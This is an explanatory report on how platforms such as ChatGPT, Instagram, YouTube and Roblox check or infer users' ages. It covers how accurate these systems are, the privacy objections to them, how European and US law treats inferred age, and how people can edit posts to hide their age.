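Meta requires users of Facebook and Instagram to be at least 13, but a 12-year-old can get round a question about age by typing a false date of birth. In the summer of 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, opened ChatGPT accounts with stated ages from 13 to 19. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, ChatGPT asked for an age each time but never for proof.

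Several laws now expect platforms to do more than ask users their age. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires "highly effective" age checks where a service restricts content to adults. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 lets a company choose between estimating its users' ages and giving everybody the protections meant for children. Stewart and colleagues note that neither law sets an acceptable error rate. Straight Arrow News' *Meta announces new age-verification safeguards, but the kids aren't having it* reports that Australia bans under-16s from social media and France bans under-15s. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that Meta has blocked more than 750,000 accounts in Australia that it judged to belong to under-16s.

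Regulators are also pressing companies over existing rules. In April 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to keep under-13s off its platforms, according to OPB's *EU says Meta is failing to keep underage users off Facebook* (2026). Meta disagreed and said that working out people's ages is a problem for the whole industry.

The most detailed requirements come from Meta's settlement with attorneys general from most US states, who had accused it of deliberately designing Facebook and Instagram to hook young people. A federal judge signed the settlement on 26 August 2026, and PPC Land (2026) puts the maximum payments at $17.2 billion over ten years. According to *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI* (Ortutay, 2026), Meta agreed to improve its age checks and submit them to regular outside audits. The settlement sets targets for the share of minors Meta wrongly identifies as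 over 18. When Meta removes a user for being under 13, it must also check the ages of that user's friends.

### How ChatGPT's age prediction works

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was building a system to recognise users under 18. The announcement followed the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. OpenAI acknowledged that its principles conflicted here and wrote that it put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom.

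OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT on 20 January 2026. The system estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18, which is easier than estimating their exact age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics people discuss, but doesn't give the weight of each signal.

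When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, or has incomplete information, it defaults to the under-18 version of ChatGPT. Its estimate can change, so an account treated as an adult's for months may switch to that version. OpenAI then notifies the owner by email and in ChatGPT.

Since 18 August 2026, the version of ChatGPT for under-18s has been ChatGPT for Teens, which is the same chatbot with different settings. OpenAI applies these settings to anyone who states an age of 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). They reduce exposure to gore, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role-play, and material that promotes extreme dieting, and they steer students towards a tutoring mode. OpenAI promises not to show advertisements in these accounts.

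An adult who ends up there by mistake can appeal through Persona, an identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. It deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. Once somebody has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

Users can also opt out of age prediction by verifying their age, but the "Verify age" option doesn't appear in the settings of accounts that OpenAI already treats as adult. Adults whom the system has classified correctly may therefore be unable to opt out through the settings, though they can email OpenAI to object.

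### Instagram, YouTube and Roblox

Meta looks at more than OpenAI does. In Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026), the company describes software that searches posts, comments, captions and profiles for clues such as birthday celebrations or a mention of a school grade. Ortutay adds that on Instagram the clues include what people like and linger on, who their friends are, and when they log in. Somebody who is never online during school hours may be a pupil. (They may also be a teacher.)

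In May 2026 Meta added software that scans photos and videos. eWEEK's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) listed height and bone structure among the things it looks for. In July Meta corrected its announcement to say that the software uses no biometric data and does not identify anyone, but recognises general visual patterns which suggest that someone underage is in the picture. But that person may not be the account's owner, since parents post many photographs of children.

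If Meta concludes that a user is probably under 13, it deactivates the account and deletes it unless the owner proves their age. If it suspects that a user who gave an adult birthday is a teenager, it moves them to a Teen Account, which limits who can contact them and what they see. Users who try to change their listed age from under 18 to over 18 must show an ID or let Yoti, another age-checking company, estimate their age from their face.

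In 2025, Google began using AI to tell adults from minors by their YouTube watch histories. But several people may share an account, so parents who play cartoons for a toddler on their own account could easily build up a history that looks like a child's.

The gaming site Roblox uses software to estimate age from a video selfie rather than from behaviour, and only players who want to chat must take one. Roblox says that it deletes the video afterwards. It lets children under 13 join, so it has less reason to look for them and is mainly concerned with who talks to whom. Roblox asks far more of the people it checks than Meta or YouTube does, but it checks them openly and tells them why.

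Koh (2026) explains in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* that Anthropic has the strictest policy among chatbots. The company requires an account, analyses activity for signs that the user is under 18, and closes the account if it finds any. Google has safeguards for teenagers who register with its chatbot, Gemini, but people can also use Gemini without an account, which leaves little history to analyse.

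### How often the systems are wrong

The best-known error rate for OpenAI's system comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the system had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays the report, also puts the number of under-18s using ChatGPT each week at about 100 million. If both figures held at once, the system would have treated about 12 million minors as adults. The report doesn't state how OpenAI tested the system or whether the misclassified minors were mostly 17, which would be a smaller failure than misclassifying 13-year-olds.

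OpenAI has not published its own figures for how often it mistakes adults for minors or minors for adults. After ChatGPT for Teens launched, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media complained about this in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

How often the system mistakes adults for minors is even harder to assess. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were put in teen mode and worried about their privacy if they appealed, but complaints don't give an error rate. Even a low rate would matter because ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If 100 million of them are minors, wrongly flagging 1% of the adults would affect about nine million people.

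Torney's colleagues ran the most direct outside test. They registered several ChatGPT accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like young adolescents, sending about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days, during and after school hours. They asked about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and summer camps. No account moved to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and in middle school, and ChatGPT correctly gave the user's age as 13 in some replies.

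This test can't supply an error rate, because it used only a few accounts, adults played the children, and a system that relies on patterns over time may need more than a week. The result is still hard to excuse, since a system doesn't need to infer the age of a user who writes "I am 13". OpenAI may have good reasons for not trusting a single sentence, since people write in character and parents ask questions on a child's behalf. But repeated statements over a week, with homework to match, should at least have made the system unsure, and OpenAI's stated policy is to apply the teen version when unsure. The most likely explanation is that the system gives a lot of weight to the age entered at sign-up, which would make it weakest at detecting children who signed up as adults, the users it is meant to find.

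Meta published no accuracy figures with its May announcement, according to eWEEK, though it claims that AI review of reported accounts is more accurate than human review alone. It also reports placing millions of suspected teenagers in Teen Accounts, but that total includes any adults it moved by mistake. The settlement should improve matters. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* describes numerical ceilings on errors and an independent auditor. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer and now a prominent critic of the company, told Fortune (2026) that the settlement's age section was "reasonably good" because it includes measurement, goals and independent testing.

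The choice of target matters as much as the audit. The goals Ortutay describes concern minors whom Meta mistakes for adults. Any company can reduce that number by flagging more accounts as minors', but most of the additional accounts will belong to young adults. Unless the company must also limit how many adults it flags, it can pass its audit by wrongly flagging more of them.

Roblox's safety chief, Matt Kaufman, has claimed that face scans are accurate to within one or two years for people aged about 5 to 25. If so, they should almost always distinguish a 9-year-old from a 19-year-old, but not a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Some users have reported worse results, and some experts doubt that face estimates are equally reliable for women and for all ethnic groups. Voice would not be an easy substitute, because audio models have mistaken young children for teenagers or adults.

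### What inference can do that a form cannot

The best argument for inference is that most people never have to prove their age. Suppose ChatGPT has 900 million adult users. Requiring proof of age from everybody would send them all to a company like Persona. If an inference system wrongly flagged 5% of adults, 45 million would have a reason to verify their age there, and some of them wouldn't bother. That could still mean collecting millions of selfies and passports, but only about a twentieth as many as universal checks would.

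Inference can also catch a false declaration after sign-up. A document check happens once, and a 20-year-old who passes it can hand the account to a younger brother the next day. A system that keeps re-estimating age might notice the change. (OpenAI gives up this advantage by ending predictions after verification, presumably as a concession to privacy.)

Supporters add that the danger to children is serious enough to justify some intrusion. Koh cites Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself in 2024 after becoming obsessed with a character on the chatbot service Character.AI, and argues that companies should be required to check ages. If only some chatbots check, she expects young users to move to the others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has accepted that asking for an ID compromises adults' privacy but called it "a worthy tradeoff", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT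 could ask to see your ID*.

Critics can answer that identifying a child helps only as much as the protections that follow. The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s even with the teen settings on. Its advisers picked 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 33% of its replies to these prompts before the August launch and in 23% afterwards, while the share of replies encouraging the user to tell a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The institute ran the two rounds of tests weeks apart, so a change in the underlying model could explain these differences. Neither round included adult accounts for comparison, so the benefit of moving a 13-year-old from an adult account to a teen one, which is the purpose of age prediction, remains unmeasured.

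### Objections to inferring everyone's age

To find the one user in ten who is a minor, a platform must also analyse the other nine. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that the Meta settlement would subject all users to "invasive age assurance" and could threaten privacy and free expression. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, also a digital rights group, argues that every method makes people hand over sensitive information that links their offline identity to what they do online.

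The foundation's claim is too broad when applied to age inference, because someone whom the model correctly judges to be an adult doesn't have to hand over any new data. Platforms can also argue that they already record what people watch and like to recommend posts and sell advertising, so an age estimate adds little. This argument is weaker for chatbots, because people tell them things they would never post. As with public posts, people who share data have not necessarily agreed to be profiled from it.

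Adults misjudged as minors face a more concrete harm. OpenAI says they keep a working account and can restore the rest with a selfie. For many people that will be a minor nuisance. It asks more of someone who uses a chatbot under a false name to discuss an illness, because they must either accept a filtered service or show their face to a company they have never heard of. The harm also grows when a platform reserves more for users it labels as adults. OpenAI had planned an "Adult Mode" with erotic chats, which its own wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed, partly because they expected minors to find a way in. It postponed the launch indefinitely in March 2026. Under that plan, minors misjudged as adults could have gained access to sexual conversations, and adults misjudged as minors would have had to identify themselves to get them.

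The third worry is that companies will use age estimates made for safety for other purposes, such as advertising. OpenAI promises in its help articles not to advertise to under-18s, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's privacy reviewers found that its official privacy and legal documents don't prohibit advertising to teenagers. The Meta settlement raises a related problem. Meta needs data about children to train a model that recognises under-13s, and ComplexDiscovery reports that the attorneys general gave up their child-privacy claims over that data.

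EPIC, an American privacy group, takes a middle position. It has long supported age checks that protect privacy, and it welcomes the settlement's limits on data collection, its yearly independent audits, and its requirement that the checks work for people from different demographic groups. Such limits are the right response to the fear that data will be reused, provided that somebody enforces them. Judging by the evidence so far, companies have made weak promises, and outsiders would struggle to catch a company that broke one.

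### A flagged teacher and a missed 13-year-old

A 31-year-old maths teacher might open a ChatGPT account in the summer and use it only in the evenings, to ask about Pythagoras, revision and a school trip. The signals that OpenAI lists would make her look like one of her pupils.

She gets an email saying her account now has teen protections. She can ignore it. The chatbot still works and shows her no advertisements, but it may suggest tutoring when she asks for worked answers, and it won't write the violent scene in her crime novel. To get the adult version back, she opens Persona's check, preferably in a web browser, because OpenAI warns that its phone apps currently show the option to some people who can't use it. She takes a selfie. If Persona also asks for an ID, the ID must show her full name, photograph and date of birth, but she may cover the document number. Persona deletes the selfie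 and any ID within a week.

The check took her a few minutes, and OpenAI now has her confirmed age on file alongside her conversations. A 19-year-old might have more trouble, because a selfie age estimate that is off by two years could put them at 17, and they would need a document to prove their age. Anyone without an accepted document would be stuck in the teen version.

The same mistake can do far more harm on Instagram. Suppose a father's account contains little except pictures of his daughter's tenth birthday, and Meta decides that the owner is under 13. Meta deactivates the account, and he will lose it unless he proves his age.

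If a 13-year-old boy tells ChatGPT he is 19, and his account behaves like those in the institute's test, he can talk about his locker and his middle-school homework for a week without any change to his account. Because nothing changes, OpenAI doesn't email him. His mother could see ChatGPT address him as a 13-year-old and conclude that the teen settings are on, a false reassurance the institute warns about. She also won't get an alert if he talks about hurting himself, since OpenAI sends alerts only to parents who have linked their account to a teenager's.

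An adult wrongly flagged as a child can complain, but a child mistaken for an adult has good reason not to. A company that judges its system by the complaints it receives will therefore find mostly wrongly flagged adults and hardly any missed children. It could correct for this only by testing the system on people whose ages it has established some other way.

### Documents and signals from the device

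| Method | Accuracy | Intrusion | Who it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from behaviour | Mistakes in both directions, rarely published | Analyses every user, but most hand over nothing | Misjudged adults who can't or won't prove their age |
| Documents from every user | Exact, if the document belongs to the user | Every user gives a company proof of identity | Anyone without an accepted document, or unwilling to show one |
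| Age checks by app stores | Depends on the store's method, and misses some devices | One check by Apple or Google instead of one for each app | Adults who can't satisfy the store |
| A "child" setting on the device | Depends on parents switching it on | Apps learn only that the user is a child | Almost no adults |

Checking identity documents is the most accurate way to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, and the most intrusive. Meta accepts IDs and promises to delete them within 30 days, but Ortutay notes that many people are uncomfortable giving a large technology company their passport or driving licence. Checking everyone's documents would also make a data leak much more harmful, because each leaked account would come with a real name.

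Meta would prefer app stores to check users' ages. It argues that a single check by Apple or Google would be more consistent and more private than a separate check for every app, and claims that 88% of American parents agree. Meta also has an obvious interest in making other companies responsible for checking age. Google, which would have to run some of these checks, objects that the plan doesn't cover desktop computers or devices that a family shares, and might not work for preinstalled apps.

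Since April 2026, app stores in Singapore have had to prevent under-18s from downloading dating apps and apps with sexual content. The stores may check age by document, credit card, face scan or analysis of how people use the service. The last method still infers age, but the app store does it instead of the platform.

Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, opposes age checks for all users. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Ambrose proposes a simpler alternative, an optional "child flag" in the operating system that a parent can switch on when setting up a device. The device would then signal to apps and websites that its user is underage, and those with age-restricted content would have to block that user from it. Adults would not have to reveal anything about themselves, and parents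 would enter the information only once.

The flag's weakness is that it relies on parents. A child whose parents never switch it on looks like an adult, and so does one who borrows an older sister's laptop. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that most parents don't use the oversight tools they already have, partly because companies make them hard to find. The flag would miss the children with the least attentive parents, and those children may need protection most.

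Inference is most useful for those children, as a second check behind the flag. It is reasonable if a wrong guess only switches on a filter that an adult can tolerate or easily remove, and if the platform publishes how often it mistakes adults for children and children for adults. Deleting an account because of a guess is much harder to justify. Platforms could also rely less on these guesses. Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher in Singapore, told Koh that the safety filters designed for young people should be the default for everyone, since chatbots harm adults too. Many adults would be annoyed if those filters restricted romantic role-play, but no one benefits from a chatbot that helps them plan a suicide, and platforms can prevent that without estimating anyone's age.

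## What does the law say about an inferred age?

Some laws push platforms to infer age, but most companies that do it have no such duty. For example, one company might collect public posts and estimate the writers' ages, while another might run telephone helplines and estimate callers' ages from the sound of their voices. Both could sell the results to advertisers and employers.

### Europe's data protection law

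The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An estimate about such a person is personal data even if it is wrong. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. An estimate of "probably 45 to 54" stored next to a caller's phone number clearly meets that test.

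An inferred age is personal data even if the posts company knows only the person's username. The GDPR counts people as identifiable if an online identifier singles them out, and a forum username leads to everything its owner has posted. The law is less clear if the company replaces each username with a code and sells only codes and ages. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for whoever keeps the key but not for a buyer with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A statistic such as "38% of this forum is over 50" is not personal data, though the company has to process personal data to calculate it.

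Processing personal data requires one of six legal bases, and a post being public is not one of them. The two realistic choices are consent and "legitimate interests". Consent must be informed and specific, so the posts company would have to ask writers who have never heard of it. To rely on legitimate interests, a company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the person's own interests don't outweigh it.

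The Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate, but the balancing step is harder to satisfy. In a 2023 case against Meta, the court held that Facebook's users could not reasonably expect it to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent, even though the service is free. People who post on a forum have even less reason to expect a stranger to sell their estimated ages. A forum that estimates ages only to keep children out of its adult section has a much better argument. The voice company also has a problem if it told callers that it was recording them to train staff, because the GDPR restricts new uses that are incompatible with the original purpose.

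### Why age gets no special protection

The GDPR has stricter rules for special categories of data: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, health, sex life, sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. The stated reason is that processing these data can put fundamental rights at particular risk. Age is not on the list, probably because schools, pension funds and shops that sell alcohol routinely need it, and a default ban would require exceptions for nearly all of them. Age discrimination law covers some of the worst uses of age data, and the GDPR gives children's data extra protection.

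The voice company's recordings aren't special category data merely because they contain voices, since the company isn't trying to identify anyone. But in 2022 the Court of Justice held that data revealing a sensitive fact indirectly also count as sensitive, in a case where the name of somebody's partner could reveal their sexual orientation. If the voice model attributes a caller's hoarseness to illness and the company records that, the company is handling health data.

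### Finding out, objecting and contesting

Both companies must tell people what they are doing. The voice company can do so at the start of a call. The posts company has to inform writers within a month of collecting their data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In 2019 Poland's regulator fined Bisnode, which had gathered details of sole traders from public registers, about €220,000 for neglecting this duty. Bisnode had emailed about 90,000 people, more than 12,000 of whom objected, but decided that writing to millions of others would cost too much. (A Warsaw court later set aside the fine but upheld the duty to inform traders who were still in business.)

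People can ask a company for a copy of their data, including an inferred age, and have mistakes corrected, but correcting a wrong age means giving the company the right one. They can also object to the company's use of the age. The company must then stop using it for direct marketing, and may continue using it for other purposes only if it has compelling grounds.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as rejecting a job application. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a specific law allows them, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human review and contest the outcome.

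In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A firm whose age estimates largely determine who gets an interview could be in the same position, which would make it harder to argue that only its client made the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result.

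In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would have helped both companies. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and GDPR* describes one that would have recognised developing and operating an AI system as a legitimate interest. Another would have made whether data are personal depend on who holds them. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a compromise text of 21 May 2026 dropped both changes, and that member states' governments were still negotiating the proposal in the Council. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had already dropped changes to the article on automated decisions.

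### Voice and text under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems mainly by what their makers intend them to do. Its rules on age depend on whether a system uses biometric data, meaning personal data that come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the GDPR, the Act doesn't require that biometric data could identify anybody. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists voice as a behavioural characteristic. The voice company is therefore doing what the Act calls biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories based on their biometric data. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 16*, lists age as a possible category.

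The Act bans biometric categorisation that aims to work out someone's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Age is not on this list either. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives a system claimed to deduce race from a voice as an example of a banned use, so the voice company could sell age estimates but not race estimates from the same calls. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban depends on what the system is meant to infer, so it probably does not apply just because a voice embedding also contains information about accent.

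Systems in the high-risk tier, below the ban, must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. The tier includes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected" attributes, which could be read to include age because it is a protected ground in discrimination law. In its draft, the Commission interprets the phrase more narrowly, as the GDPR's special categories, which is also how the preamble describes it. The draft expressly puts age estimation outside the tier. Its examples use faces and keystrokes, but the reasoning would apply equally to voice. The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

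Either company's software could still be high-risk, depending on its customers. Software intended for selecting job applicants is high-risk whatever data it uses, so an age estimator built for recruiters would be too. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. According to the draft, simply classifying people by age isn't necessarily profiling. That applies more clearly to sorting people by known birth dates than to estimating someone's age from ten years of their posts, because the estimate is a conclusion about that person.

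Age inferred from text probably falls outside the biometric rules. Both sets of guidelines exclude categorising people by their social-media activity. The draft also says that software inferring emotion from the content or style of typed text is not biometric, while software inferring it from the way someone types is. This example supports the point about age only by analogy. On this reading, the voice company could avoid the biometric rules by transcribing each call and estimating age from the words alone, though the caller would be no better informed. The posts company would come under the rules if it began analysing selfies or voice notes.

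The difference matters because anyone who uses a biometric categorisation system must tell the people exposed to it. The duty applies whether or not the system is high-risk, according to William Fry's *Part 2* (2026). In *Sistemi UI za biometrično kategorizacijo in prepoznavanje čustev*, Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, illustrates the duty with software that sorts faces into age groups. Both laws therefore require the voice company to tell callers about its estimates, but only the GDPR requires the posts company to disclose its own.

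The Act prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. A system that used voices or posts to find confused older people and pressed them to buy insurance they didn't need could well fall under this ban.

The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. They reflect amendments that postponed the high-risk rules and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

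| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on biometric categorisation by listed traits and on exploiting age | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

### California and Illinois

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so much depends on the state. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies mainly to larger businesses and those that trade in a lot of data, explicitly treats inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The Act excludes information that people have made public themselves, such as public posts, but the state's attorney general concluded in a March 2022 opinion that an inference drawn from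 public information is still personal information, and that a business must disclose it to a consumer who asks. The business doesn't have to reveal how its model works.

Deleting an inferred age is harder because the Act's right to deletion covers information a business collected from the consumer, so a company can argue that it may keep an age it worked out itself. Registered data brokers have a broader duty, and since August 2026 they have had to process deletion requests that Californians make through a single state website. From 1 January 2027, businesses that let software replace human judgement in decisions about jobs, loans or housing must warn people beforehand and, in most cases, let them opt out.

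Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written consent before it collects a "voiceprint". People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The Act excludes writing samples, so it doesn't affect the company that infers age from posts. It also excludes demographic data, which seems to include the estimated age. The voice company's risk comes from the measurements it takes to make that estimate.

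The Act doesn't define a voiceprint. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's*, a customer sued over automated ordering at a drive-through, alleging that the software analysed qualities such as pitch and could determine speakers' age, sex and accent. In 2022 a federal judge let the claim proceed because the allegations made it reasonable to infer that the company had collected voiceprints. In a 2024 case against Meta, a federal appeals court ruled that the Act doesn't cover a numerical face signature that can't identify anyone. A voice company could try the same defence, but it would have to explain why its embeddings can't identify callers, even though the ones Herron and colleagues tested could tell speakers apart.

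### The American rule on children's data

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to others that have "actual knowledge" that a user is a child. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which writes and enforces the COPPA rule, has counted recordings of a child's voice as personal information since 2013. Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million to settle claims, including that it kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely.

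The FTC's latest amendments took effect in June 2025, with most compliance due by 22 April 2026. They expanded the definition of personal information to include voiceprints and other biometric identifiers that can be used to recognise a person. The FTC had proposed adding any data derived from a voice, which would have included an estimated age, but dropped this from the final rule. It also declined to add inferences in general, because the law concerns information collected from a child.

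Under COPPA, an inferred age matters mainly as evidence of what a company knew. It is unclear whether a general-audience service has actual knowledge that a user is under 13 when a model rates this 80% likely. A service that never estimates ages can more easily say that it didn't know, so the rule gives services a reason not to estimate them.

### What X and Reddit forbid

Developers who collect posts through a platform's official data service also accept its terms. X's developer policy forbids inferring users' health, political beliefs, ethnic origin, religion, sex life, trade union membership, financial difficulties or involvement in crime. Age is not on this list or on the similar one in the GDPR. X also prohibits uses that conflict with people's reasonable expectations of privacy, and could apply that clause to a company selling individuals' ages.

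Reddit's rules forbid trying to re-identify users or infer sensitive characteristics such as health, political affiliation and sexual orientation. The rules leave Reddit to decide whether age counts as sensitive. Its terms also restrict training AI models on posts without permission, which could prevent someone from training an age classifier even if inferring age is allowed.

Such terms bind only those who agree to them. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms didn't stop the company Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. A person who pastes ten posts into a chatbot never sees the developer terms.

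### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects the data a model uses better than the inferences it produces. They pointed to earlier rulings in which the Court of Justice treated data protection law as a way to check what data an organisation held, not to challenge its assessment of that data.

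Their remedy would apply to "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations and are hard to verify because they are predictions or opinions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge inferences they thought unreasonable.

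For the two invented companies, the reliability test would matter most. The voice company would have to publish its error for callers like its own, compared with a proper baseline, and could not rely on a good score from recordings made in a quiet studio. The posts company would have to explain how it handles older writers, whose ages models tend to underestimate. An employer buying either product would struggle to show that age is relevant, however accurate the estimate, because an applicant's age is rarely a good reason to reject them.

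But age might not qualify as high-risk, because a birth certificate can verify it and many people share their age freely. The proposal would probably cover an age estimate used to refuse someone a job or loan, but not one used to choose which advertisements they see, even though someone who isn't shown a job advertisement may lose the chance of getting the job.

Another objection is that existing law already does much of this. Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2020 that the GDPR's accuracy requirement applies to opinions as well as facts. The rulings in *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also strengthened people's ability to challenge scores and have them explained. But neither ruling requires a company to justify an ordinary inference in advance, which is the part of the proposal that would help people who never learn they have been profiled.

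It is also unclear who would decide what is "reasonable". A broad right could burden journalists and researchers, who routinely draw conclusions about people from public records, and it would probably face a free-speech challenge in the United States. Limiting the right to companies that make consequential decisions would address most of these concerns, but it would leave out brokers whose lists cause harm later.

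### Lawful uses and weak enforcement

Much age inference is lawful. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, such as privately guessing a stranger's age. Researchers can publish group statistics if they handle the underlying posts properly. A platform in Europe can estimate ages for safety if it has a legal basis and tells its users. However, the EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms from showing profiling-based adverts to people they are reasonably certain are minors. In most of the United States, a company can estimate an adult's age from public posts and use the estimate to target advertising.

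The rules against misuse are hardest to enforce when the company is abroad. The American firm Clearview AI built a face-recognition database from public photographs. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024, but Clearview had no office in the EU and said the GDPR didn't apply to it.

People who sue may also struggle to show that an inference harmed them. Austria's postal service estimated which political parties people favoured from characteristics such as their age and address, and one man sued because he was offended by the affinity it assigned him. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that breaking the GDPR doesn't automatically entitle anyone to compensation. A claimant must prove some damage, though it need not be serious.

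A person first has to find out that a company has inferred their age. The company that analyses posts leaves no trace on the accounts it reads, and the inferred age may be stored in a data column that its clients never mention. The right to ask for a copy helps only people who know which company to ask.

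## What can keep age from being inferred?

People who don't know a company has inferred their age can't ask it to delete the result, so it helps to make the inference harder. People can change what they post or how they sound, and the companies that store posts or run the models can limit what others learn from them. Researchers have tested defences for text and voice, but they mostly report one score for several traits together or for identity, so there are few figures for age alone.

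### Three ways to edit a post

Suppose a woman posts this on a British forum in September 2026:

> Turned 47 on Saturday. Our eldest starts university next month, which feels wrong, because I still remember queuing outside Woolworths in 1994 with my paper-round money for the Oasis album. Anyone else's knees gone?

The simplest defence is to delete "47" and "1994". This takes almost nothing away from her post, but it hides very little about her age. Fans queued for Oasis albums between 1994 and 1997, and British children mostly do paper rounds between 13 and 16, so a reader can still work out that she was born between about 1978 and 1984 and is now 42 to 48.

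She could instead ask a large language model (LLM) to rewrite the post so that it hides her age. The result might look like this:

> Had a birthday at the weekend. One of the kids moves out soon, which feels wrong, because it seems no time since I was saving up for music. Anyone else getting creaky?

A reader can now infer only that she has a nearly grown-up child and remembers paying for music, so she is probably between 40 and 60. But nobody will reply with their own story about queuing for that album, and she may have written the post to get such replies.

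She could instead leave out the birthday and the album and post the rest unchanged. Most parents of an 18-year-old are between about 38 and 58, so this hides her age about as well as the rewrite does and keeps her own words. It fails if she doesn't realise that the album reveals more about her age than the university does, or if she wrote about her paper round in another post last year.

### Can people spot the clue?

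*Beyond PII*, a study by researchers at the University of Chicago and Google, tested whether people notice such clues. The researchers showed 240 American adults four short comments each from SynthPAI, the set of comments by fictional people, and asked which of eight traits an LLM could infer. Each comment revealed one trait. Participants rated that trait as likely to be inferable 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. Age was among the traits they recognised little better than chance. When a comment revealed the writer's occupation instead, participants picked age most often.

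The researchers then told participants which trait each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. They succeeded in 28% of their rewrites. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded for 50% of the comments. Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal information, succeeded for 24% when it inserted placeholders and 12% when it used more general words, even though these figures leave out the comments in which it found nothing.

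Most people reworded the comment. To see which strategies worked, the researchers examined 124 rewrites, choosing roughly equal numbers of successes and failures where they could. This makes the success rates below much higher than the overall 28%, but they are still useful for comparing strategies. Some rewrites used more than one strategy.

| Strategy | Share of the 124 rewrites | Success rate |
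|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting words | 33% | 63% |
| Using a more general term | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant information | 10% | 58% |

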